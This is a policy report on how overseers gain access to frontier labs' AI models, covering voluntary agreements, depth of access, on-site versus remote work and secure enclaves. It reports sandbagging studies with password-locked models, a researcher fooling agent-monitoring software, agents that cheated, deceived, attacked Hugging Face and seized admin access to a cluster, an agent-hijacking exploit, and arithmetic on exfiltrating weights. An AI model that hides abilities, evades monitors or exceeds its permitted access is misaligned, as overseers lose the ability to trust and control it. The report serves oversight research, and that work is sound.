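At the federal level, access to the labs' models depends on their consent. The presidential order of June 2026 on testing before release explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. CAISI works under agreements with individual companies. Its forerunner signed the first of these in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, and they covered major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory right to a model either. Both institutes send their own staff or partners, and their agreements with the labs set out what they must keep confidential. If a lab refused to show either institute its internal model, the institute could complain and ministers or officials could apply other pressure, but neither institute could fine the lab.

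The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page with four layers of control. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an external auditor or evaluator assess it independently, and make a board committee responsible for the whole system.

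The Accord's wording covers the model that the lab withheld better than much of the legislation does. The companies promise to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, so the promise applies before a model is released. An external auditor checking whether that monitoring works could reasonably ask to see how it applies to an internal model. But each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. An auditor refused access could report this to the board committee. If the committee sided with management, the auditor would have no further step under the Accord. A consumer-protection agency might argue that the company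 had misled the public by promising audits and then obstructing them, but winning would not by itself give anyone access to the model.

Some of the deepest access to internal models in 2026 has come by invitation, as with METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI. No state inspector in America has a clear right to the same access. An invitation can work faster than a law because no court has to decide whether the law covers the model. It also suits the lab's security staff, who can agree on the rooms, devices and logs in advance.

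A lab that grants access by invitation is most likely to withdraw it when the overseer most needs it. A lab with an ordinary but embarrassing safety problem may still let evaluators in, because turning them away would look worse. If its leaders were using a secret model to gain power, they would have far more to lose from an inspection than from bad publicity. They might also accept an EU fine to avoid an inspection. Fines and invitations both let the people who control the model decide whether overseers get in, and only a right of entry backed by a court would take that decision away from them.

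## How deep the access goes

An overseer can enter a lab by law or by invitation, but what they find out there depends on how much they may see and do. Some overseers can only send questions to a model. Others can examine its weights, read the lab's records and talk to its staff.

The usual terms for depth of access come from software testing, where a tester who cannot see a program's code treats it as a "black box". *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied these terms to AI and added "outside-the-box" access, which covers the records and people around a model. Bucknall and Trager's 2023 report for the Oxford Martin School looked at what access outside researchers need and helped develop the idea of structured access, in which outsiders use a controlled interface that lets them do more with a model while guarding against misuse.

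Suppose a lab reports that its new model cannot write working code for breaking into computers, and an overseer suspects that the model is hiding the ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A lab could train a model to sandbag, a failed attempt to remove a dangerous skill could cause it by accident, or a future model might do it for reasons of its own.

### Queries only

Black-box access lets the overseer send the model inputs and read its answers. If the model fails at 1,000 independent attempts to write a certain kind of code, the overseer can be 95% confident that its success rate on such requests is below about 0.3%. But this assumes that the model tries as hard in the test as it would elsewhere, which the overseer doubts. A refusal can also look like an inability when safety training or a filter blocks the answer. No number of failures can prove that the model lacks the ability,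 although one working piece of code would prove that it has it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on this question. A red team trained five models, some of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others were honest, but the red team could give them odd habits to confuse the investigators. A blue team of three or four people then had a fixed number of hours to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming. They could not do so reliably by reading transcripts and varying the prompts, because a model trained to imitate a weaker one was hard to distinguish from one that really was weaker.

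*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. This access lets the overseer see the answers that the audited system itself would give in practice. It also exposes less than any deeper access would. A rival could use the answers for distillation, but the overseer learns almost nothing about how the lab built the model.

### Extra outputs and versions without safeguards

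Grey-box access adds some information about how the model reaches its answers, or removes a barrier between the overseer and the model. The lab might show the raw reasoning the model writes while working on a problem, supply a helpful-only version, or share the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. It might also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the overseer chooses.

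Researchers draw the boundaries between these terms differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts raw reasoning and helpful-only versions as black-box access, while Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning with the deeper, white-box methods. Two labs that both report "black-box testing" may therefore have given their evaluators very different access.

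In the example, overseers can largely rule out refusal as an explanation for the model's failures by testing a helpful-only version. The model's raw reasoning might show it solving the problem and then deciding to give a wrong answer. But a model trained directly to underperform may do so without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Fine-tuning worked best in the contest. A very small amount of training on correct answers brought out the full performance of the models that were hiding abilities. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Fine-tuning may still be enough for an overseer who mainly wants to know how dangerous the model could be. But Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities for their own reasons.

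Each of these outputs carries a risk. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyberattack, and the word probabilities can reveal details of the model's architecture. Raw reasoning can be sensitive too. Sato reports that METR redacted some of the longer extracts from the model's reasoning when it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, but that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

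### Weights and activations

With white-box access, the overseer can examine the model's weights and its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. The overseer can then search for failures by changing the activations directly, or train a probe, a simple classifier that checks the activations for signs of deception, for example.

Access to a model's internals can provide evidence that something is absent, which black-box tests struggle to do. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of sample conversations. An overseer could also check the activations for signs of knowledge that the model does not show in its answers.

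The methods are still unreliable. In the sandbagging contest, probes gave better evidence than transcripts, but odd behavior in the honest models caused false alarms, and the blue team had trouble deciding when to trust the results. External evaluators also had little experience with the labs' own models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no case of external evaluators piloting white-box access on a model with secret weights.

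The obvious danger is that someone copies the weights. Keeping them on the lab's servers does not entirely prevent this, because some combinations of weights and activations would let an overseer reconstruct part of the model. A small subset of the weights would probably reveal much less.

### Records and staff

Outside-the-box access covers code, training data, internal test results, logs and conversations with employees. If a model appears to have no knowledge of hacking but its training data included a lot of material on it, overseers have reason to test it further. The lab's own tests might also show that an earlier version was much better at hacking.

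METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how much a single figure can matter. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and sample test data, and questioned key employees. Of the items that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR considered only two important to its assessment. These were an estimate of the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used to train Opus 4, and details on how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The estimate matters because a large hidden jump in ability is less likely if a model took only modestly more effective compute than a predecessor that researchers already understand. METR agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.1 partly because of information that the public could not check.

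Records and conversations mainly expose know-how. They can also mislead overseers, because the lab usually chooses which records to show. Even if every document an overseer reads is accurate, the lab may have left out one showing that it trained the model to fail.

### Access levels and assurance levels

Two proposals from January 2026 turn these kinds of access into scales. Charnock and colleagues base theirs on what the lab provides. Access Level 1 (AL1) consists of queries, raw reasoning, helpful-only versions, filters that the evaluator can switch off, and basic information about training and safeguards. AL2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and detailed descriptions of the lab's own tests. AL3 adds activations, a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports. AL1 and AL2 give evaluators at least 20 business days, and AL3 gives them more.

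The paper matches its three access levels to standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. It interprets AL1 as the minimum, but acknowledges that others may read the Code differently. It also argues that labs could already offer AL2 without much risk to security. Time may be the more immediate problem, since outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

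*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead grades how confident an auditor can be in an audit's result. Its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to whole companies as well as single models, and higher levels require auditors to take less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries, several model versions, raw reasoning, a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
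| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access, training data, safety-related messages, authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, weights, unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

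The costs are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible.

An overseer looking for a hidden capability would want at least AAL-2, the first level at which auditors investigate sandbagging. At this level, auditors also check that the model they test is the one the lab deploys. Without this check, a lab could hide a capability by handing over a weaker model.

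### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR (2025) planned to assess each AI company as a whole instead of one model at a time. Its first attempt, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how each company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was.

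METR describes the same package of access for all four companies, and says it tried not to invite comparisons between them. In one project that went further, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving AI agent to test the software that monitors such agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

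The main question was whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

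Some of the evidence was public or came from METR's own tests, including cases in which agents cheated or deceived people to finish hard tasks, although the companies reported further incidents privately. METR's view of monitoring depended more on private evidence. It concluded that reading the models' reasoning was likely to work as a safeguard, because the most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this conclusion was based partly on non-public details of the models' architecture and on statements that the companies had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. The same evidence would help an overseer looking for a hidden capability, since a model that has to write out its steps is less able to hide them.

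The companies could not veto the public report, and METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR states that no other redactions were important to the conclusions, but acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. To preserve its relationships with the companies, METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

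Any company could also withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. This weakens the report as evidence about the industry, because readers cannot tell whether a company other than the four named took part and left. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

METR gets access to labs by agreement, but it has still criticised one in public. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on non-public material from Anthropic and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

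### Whether deeper access is always better

Apollo Research also has an interest in the outcome of this debate. Its staff helped write both the 2024 paper on black-box access and *Frontier AI Auditing*, which also had contributors from METR and Transluce. The papers' technical case is still strong, because white-box access allows every test that black-box access does, and many more.

An overseer can have deeper access without holding a copy of the weights. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access, the overseer can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. This allows the same tests as full white-box access, so a lab can keep its weights to itself and still let others study how they work. It is difficult, however, to build an interface that is flexible enough for the overseer and does not leak the model piece by piece. Secure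 enclaves may help, but Charnock and colleagues think they first need to become more efficient and easier to use.

More data can also take more time to interpret than an overseer has. An evaluator with one week might learn little from the activations, yet the lab's added exposure would begin on the first day. If an evaluator suspects that a model has a hidden capability, it makes sense to start with a helpful-only version and fine-tuning, then ask for a few specific facts about training, and examine the activations if the results conflict.

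An overseer looking for a secret loyalty may need the activations much sooner. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box tests are very unlikely to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), even if the evaluators have the full training data. But if the overseer suspects that the lab's leaders are using a model in secret, the activations of the disclosed models will not help. The overseer would need staff who are willing to talk and records of how the lab uses its computers.

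## On-site and remote access

How much an overseer can see depends only partly on where they work. Staff who will talk and records of computer use seem easiest to find inside the lab's building, but an overseer with a desk there can still see very little, and one in another city can read most of what matters.

### Where the data sits and who can watch

On-site access means the overseer works in the lab's building, on the lab's machines, with data that stays on the lab's systems. Lab staff can watch them work. With remote access, the overseer works somewhere else, usually on their own machine. They may reach the lab's systems over a network, or the lab may send them a copy of what they need. Many arrangements fall between the two.

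| Arrangement | Where the protected data sits | Whose machine | Who can watch the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk at the lab | Lab | Lab's | Lab staff, in person and through logs |
| Guarded reading room | Lab, or a computer in the room | Room operator's | Guards and the room's operator |
| Lab laptop used elsewhere | Lab | Lab's | The lab, through software only |
| Network access from the overseer's office | Weights at the lab, questions and answers in both places | Overseer's | The lab can log questions but cannot see the office |
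| Copy sent to the overseer | Overseer's office | Overseer's | Nobody at the lab |

None of these arrangements determines how deep the access goes. A lab could limit an on-site visitor to sending questions to a model, or let someone in another country run any computation on the weights through an interface. METR (2025) relied on documents, written answers and interviews to review Anthropic's sabotage report, all of which Anthropic could have provided remotely.

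In practice, place and depth often go together, because a lab will show more to someone it can watch.

### A terabyte and a page

Keeping the data on the lab's machines lets the lab limit how much of it can leave. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and the lab stores each one in a single byte. The weights then take up a trillion bytes, or about 1 TB. If the lab allows only 10 MB a day to leave the machines that overseers use, a thief who copied the weights through that gap would need:

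1,000,000 MB ÷ 10 MB per day = 100,000 days, or about 270 years

A thief could cut the time to about 137 years by compressing each parameter to half a byte, with some loss of quality. A limit on each account would be much weaker than a limit on the total, since someone who controlled 100 accounts with 10 MB each could take the weights in less than three years. Even with these methods, the lab would have a long time to notice.

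The same limit of 10 MB a day does almost nothing to protect ideas. A page of plain text is about 3 kB, so the limit allows more than 3,000 pages a day, and a key training idea fits on one page. The 61-page internal report that METR and Redwood Research wrote about OpenAI's monitoring would use less than 2% of the daily limit. Lowering the limit would not solve the problem, because a limit strict enough to block a single page would also keep overseers from sending out their findings, and they could still remember the page and write it down at home.

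Limits on network traffic also don't stop someone from copying data by filming a screen. The largest standard QR code holds just under 3 kB, so a phone that continuously filmed 30 of them a second could in principle record a terabyte in about 130 days. The thief would need software on the lab's machine to turn the weights into codes, and would have to film for four months without being noticed. This is an unlikely way to steal a whole model, but photographing a page of notes would be much easier.

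A strict limit also affects where overseers do their analysis. At about four characters per token, 10 MB holds roughly 2.5 million tokens of a model's output, and an evaluator who runs thousands of long tests would soon exceed that. The lab would then have to let the evaluator analyse the results on the lab's machines and take out only the conclusions. To protect its ideas, the lab has to show the overseer only those the overseer needs to see, and rely on confidentiality agreements for those.

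### Leaks and blind spots

Remote overseers log in from outside the lab, so anyone who steals their login can do the same. In one of the two security incidents that METR disclosed in August 2026, attackers stole an API key, a code that lets software use a model over a network. The key only gave access to public models, but the theft of a key to an unreleased model could have been serious.

Remote work also leaves material on the evaluator's own systems. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes two ways to limit the damage from a breach. Staff refer to each unreleased model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. For each evaluation, METR also makes a separate copy of its testing code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. An attacker who got in would find less material and have more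 trouble working out which lab it came from.

Some remote tests go wrong because of the model itself. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models acted beyond the intended limits of a test. Tests of hacking ability sometimes use model versions with weaker safeguards, and a lab has less control over these when they run on a partner's systems. Testing inside the lab does not guarantee containment either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal evaluations.

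On-site overseers create fewer copies of sensitive material than remote ones, but they see and hear more of what happens at the lab. They may pass a whiteboard or learn the name of a project they were not supposed to know about. The lab has reason to worry about these chance discoveries, but they are also a large part of the case for letting overseers in. Someone who works only from documents can ask only about what the documents mention. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

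A lab could provide some of this remotely, for example by letting an overseer in another city read staff messages or hold private video calls with employees. It would be harder to reproduce a chance conversation in which an engineer sits down next to an evaluator and mentions something odd.

Apollo Research has proposed training-run assessments, in which a third party examines intermediate versions of a model, the tasks and rewards that shaped it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. These assessments would be difficult to do entirely from outside the lab. The records of a large training run could far exceed any reasonable limit on outgoing data, so the assessor would probably have to study them on the lab's machines. To learn how the developer responded to a warning, the assessor would also want to speak to the people who received it.

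### Cost and speed

Remote testing is usually quicker to set up, because the lab only has to open an account. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists several examples. SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 in eight days in April 2026. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over two weeks in November 2025 and reached preliminary findings ten days after it received the first version. By contrast, more than nine weeks passed between Sam Altman's promise of embedded evaluators and the day OpenAI signed agreements with four of them. On-site overseers, however, can often settle a question in a short conversation when the same exchange might take days by email.

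On-site work also takes up the lab's staff, especially if someone has to watch the visitors. A lab that assigned one full-time observer to each of six evaluators would need six extra people. A single observer for the whole team would take less staff time but would miss more.

Some costs of an investigation depend more on the work than on where it is done. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the forum version of the report on the Hugging Face attack, cites METR's estimate that the investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI tokens, which OpenAI paid for. The investigators would have needed the same analysis if they had worked from home. But evaluators who rely on a lab for this funding need the lab to continue providing it.

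### Watching the overseer

According to Reuters, one idea that labs and evaluators discussed in October 2026 was to have lab employees observe embedded teams as they worked. An observer could notice someone photographing a screen or opening files unrelated to the assessment. But the observer would also see the tests and learn which employees had spoken to the evaluators. The lab could then prepare its models for the tests, and employees with criticisms might keep quiet.

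Remote access alone does not keep evaluators' questions private, because the lab can record every question sent through an ordinary network interface. In a post quoted by MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), three Google DeepMind researchers write that Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts in a 2026 pilot at the company. They expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. For example, a government tester might want to ask about a weapon without revealing to the lab what the government knows.

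Labs have a good reason to monitor what leaves their systems, but a much weaker one to read an overseer's questions. A lab could search bags, ban phones and limit outgoing data without looking at the overseer's screen. Not seeing the screen would make it harder for the lab to notice an overseer looking through unrelated files, so someone both sides trust might have to check the access logs instead.

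### METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's first visit of 2026 lasted three weeks, during which one researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, according to a METR post of 26 March. Such a visit is easy for a lab to manage because it involves one visitor with a defined task and an end date. It also gives the visitor little reason to look at anything else.

OpenAI hosted two separate pieces of work that summer. METR and Redwood's review of its monitoring system ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to a Reuters report on Channel NewsAsia, both researchers had an escort on site and their OpenAI devices stayed in the building.

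The Hugging Face investigation began as a shorter visit with a narrower subject. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three people who visited OpenAI: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. The work was planned for two days but took six, over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back to examine more data and run more experiments. They received the fuller transcripts only on the last visit.

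On-site access did not give the investigators control over the scope. Greenblatt (2026) notes in his own post that OpenAI defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July. But according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, OpenAI's agents also gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. The investigation did not cover this, even though a group of agents controlling a lab's own computers is arguably more worrying than an attack on another company.

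The investigators also could not query the main model involved in the attack. According to another comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

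It is hard to say how much the investigation gained from being on site. The gaps that the researchers noticed were in the data, so they might have found them from their own offices. Their return visits made more difference, because they could examine the new material after working out what was missing. A remote investigation with several rounds of questions could have done the same if OpenAI had been willing to send such sensitive transcripts outside. It probably would not have been, since it kept even its own devices on the premises during the monitoring review.

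Anthropic's arrangement with METR is broad in scope. Reuters reported on 15 October that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic is planning three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the third.

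Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay off limits. Customers have not agreed to let METR read their data, but the data might show how people misuse a model. Legal privilege protects a company's dealings with its lawyers, which could include an internal inquiry into a serious incident. A model's architecture can be described on a page, so limits on data volume could not protect it. But METR's assessment of four companies earlier in the year relied partly on non-public details of their models' architecture to judge whether written reasoning was a useful safeguard.

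Using Anthropic's risk assessment teams as the benchmark for METR's access also has a drawback. If the company's leaders hid a project from those teams, METR would probably not learn of it unless someone else told them.

Because METR also assesses OpenAI, the six would need to keep what they learn at Anthropic from colleagues who work at OpenAI on those assessments. Company laptops help keep the files separate. METR's general rules on codenames and restricted code help too, but they depend on people being careful in conversation, and the most valuable ideas are short enough to reveal by accident.

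### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November give its four assessors different tasks and access. Apollo Research's team can study selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can examine versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. thezvi notes that OpenAI described this work as narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

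Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of its trained models, and both sides hope to follow this in early 2027 with about eight weeks of work and broader access. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work.

According to Von Arx, none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service its staff use. Von Arx also told Boise State Public Radio that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo Research can speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information because of technical difficulty or security risks, or to protect intellectual property.

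OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally.

The rule about unlisted staff removes much of the benefit of being on site, because an employee worried about a manager's conduct is unlikely to talk if OpenAI has to be told first. thezvi adds that staff have reason to be cautious because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's work on Hugging Face, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. All three criticised the new terms, arguing that they would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. The researchers have a dispute with the company, but they also know better than most outsiders how such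 arrangements work there.

These limits matter less for some of the assessors' questions. METR can look for misaligned behaviour in training transcripts without reading staff messages. Checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules would be much harder, and thezvi notes that none of the four has that task.

### How government institutes test models

Government institutes can do much of their testing without working on-site at a lab. In a July 2025 survey, published as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British institutes among its outside testers. It said outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final release candidates. Getting early versions gives testers more time, and they can then check whether their results still hold for the final candidates.

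According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, which helped it understand how the system worked. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two security flaws. Its experts first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

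Remote access suits this kind of test because a real attacker would also work from outside. But it gives overseers little information about how a lab trains its models or uses them internally. Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

miclchen notes that the UK AI Security Institute was one of the evaluators that had little time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Working on-site at Anthropic would have helped the institute only if it had also received access to the model earlier.

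### Guarded reading rooms

Volkov and colleagues model their secure rooms for auditors on SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), where intelligence agencies let people study secrets without taking them home. A SCIF keeps out phones and blocks sound and electromagnetic signals. Armed guards protect it, and staff regularly search it for devices left behind. Auditors in the secure rooms can work directly with the model weights.

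Auditors with tightly limited network access can't use the white-box methods that depend on the weights, but if labs give them copies of the weights instead, some may leak. A guarded room allows deep access while making it very hard to remove a terabyte of data.

The locked-down laptop from the same proposal is cheaper than the room but less secure. The lab can monitor the laptop for unusual activity and lock it remotely, but cannot stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone, which the room is meant to prevent.

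The main objection is that the rooms would slow auditors down. Volkov and colleagues do not know whether productivity would fall by 20%, a factor of two or a factor of ten. An evaluator with ten working days would get the equivalent of five days if the factor were two, and one day if it were ten. They also give no detailed cost estimate, but believe the rooms could be worth the money in universities and cities with many AI researchers. They suggest borrowing existing rooms or putting up temporary ones.

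Computing power is a harder problem. Auditors need powerful machines to run a frontier model, and the Hugging Face investigation suggests that they may also need a lot of AI help to read the results. The room must either contain those machines and a copy of the weights, which means guarding a second building, or have a connection to the lab. A connection is easier to provide, but the lab then has to secure it, and the room has less advantage over a locked-down laptop. If the lab has built an interface that lets auditors experiment on the weights without copying them, there is even less reason to have a special room.

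A lab that ran the room where auditors work could watch them and refuse them entry. A university or government agency would give auditors more independence from the lab, but the lab would have to trust that institution's guards, technicians and computers as well as the auditors.

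## Secure enclaves and proofs that reveal only the answer

An auditor in a guarded room has to trust whoever runs the room. A secure enclave serves the same purpose as the room, but it is a hardware-protected area inside a computer, and the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter its contents. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes it as a protected slice of the processor and memory where the computer can decrypt data and work on it in isolation from the rest of the machine.

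An enclave lets a lab and an overseer who do not trust each other test a model together without the lab seeing the test questions or the overseer seeing the weights.

### How a double-blind test works

Suppose a government institute has 500 secret questions about dangerous biology and wants to know how many of them an unreleased model can answer. Sending the questions to the model over an ordinary network connection would expose them to the lab, and if the lab gave the institute a copy of the weights, that copy could leak.

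The two sides instead choose a server whose processor and graphics chip both support enclaves. Large models run on graphics chips, and Nvidia's H100 was the first one to support enclaves.

The lab and the institute then need to know what software the server is running. They can check this through attestation, a statement signed by the hardware. As the server starts up, it computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each layer of software. Changing a single byte of the software changes its hash. The hardware signs the hashes with its own key, and the lab and the institute compare them with the hashes of the software they agreed on. An extra program that recorded the questions would cause a mismatch.

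The lab encrypts its weights and the institute encrypts its questions. Each releases its key only to an enclave that has passed the check, so the server's operator cannot read the files it holds.

Both sides must also approve the program that will run on the data. Here it would load the model, ask the 500 questions, compare the answers with a marking key and count the correct ones. The institute can write this program using made-up weights and questions, and the lab can read every line before it signs.

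Finally, the program sends out only the agreed result, such as 212 out of 500, and the enclave shuts down and erases its data. An approved program could also fine-tune the model or examine its activations inside the enclave, so even deep tests don't have to expose the weights.

### OpenMined's pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for working with private data, has organised the main trials of this method. Its founder, Andrew Trask, helped develop the underlying theory in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). Trask, Bluemke and colleagues start from the problem that people usually share information by handing over a copy, which the recipient can then use for anything. Structured transparency means arranging the flow of information so that it serves only an agreed purpose.

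The theory has five parts. Input privacy keeps each side's data hidden during the computation, and output privacy limits what anyone can work out from the result. Input verification checks that the data are what their owner claims, and output verification checks that the computation ran as agreed. Flow governance determines who may change the rules. An enclave mainly provides input privacy and, through attestation, output verification, but it does much less for the other three.

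The first pilot took place in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the pilot used GPT-2 (a small public model from 2019) and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the secret material. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and OpenMined's PySyft software handled the proposals and approvals.

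The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest writing and approving the computation. The pilot showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but it provided little evidence about testing a frontier model, which may need many connected chips. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those chips could reveal secrets. The outside researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would matter to a lab.

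The next pilot used real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a test of one of Google's Gemini models in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (August 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, evaluated it first, using unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry body that develops benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then evaluated it using its own questions.

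The procedure worked, according to the announcements, which don't include the model's results. Google does not publish the model's size, but Flash-Lite is a light, cheap version that was already on sale, so Google risked less than it would have with an unreleased flagship. The enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud, so they had to protect the evaluators' questions from the company that owned the machines.

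Isaac and colleagues note that contracts and promises not to log prompts already protected evaluators' questions. An enclave adds technical evidence that the lab could not read them, which matters most to evaluators for whom a promise is not enough. The American standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

### Anthropic's confidential inference

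Labs have their own reasons to build enclaves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design that the lab developed with the security company Pattern Labs to protect model weights and customers' messages.

Most of the software that runs a model changes often, so the design leaves it outside the protected area. Only a small program called the loader handles decrypted data. It decrypts incoming data, passes it to the chip that runs the model and returns encrypted results. The loader runs only code that several engineers have reviewed. A separate computer, the keyserver, checks the loader's attestation before releasing the decryption keys.

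Anthropic presented this as early research and acknowledged that the methods for sharing encrypted memory between the main processor and the AI chip were not yet well established. It would therefore still have to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates one customer's machine from another's.

The keyserver could be useful to overseers, although Anthropic did not design it for them. If the weights could be decrypted only with a key it released, its records would show every machine that had loaded the model. Anthropic says it is exploring versions in which other parties check the code and run their own keyservers. An overseer running one could refuse to release a key for unapproved software. However, this would also let the overseer shut down the lab's service, accidentally or deliberately.

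### Cryptography without a trusted chip

Everyone who uses an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. Two other methods replace most of that trust with mathematics.

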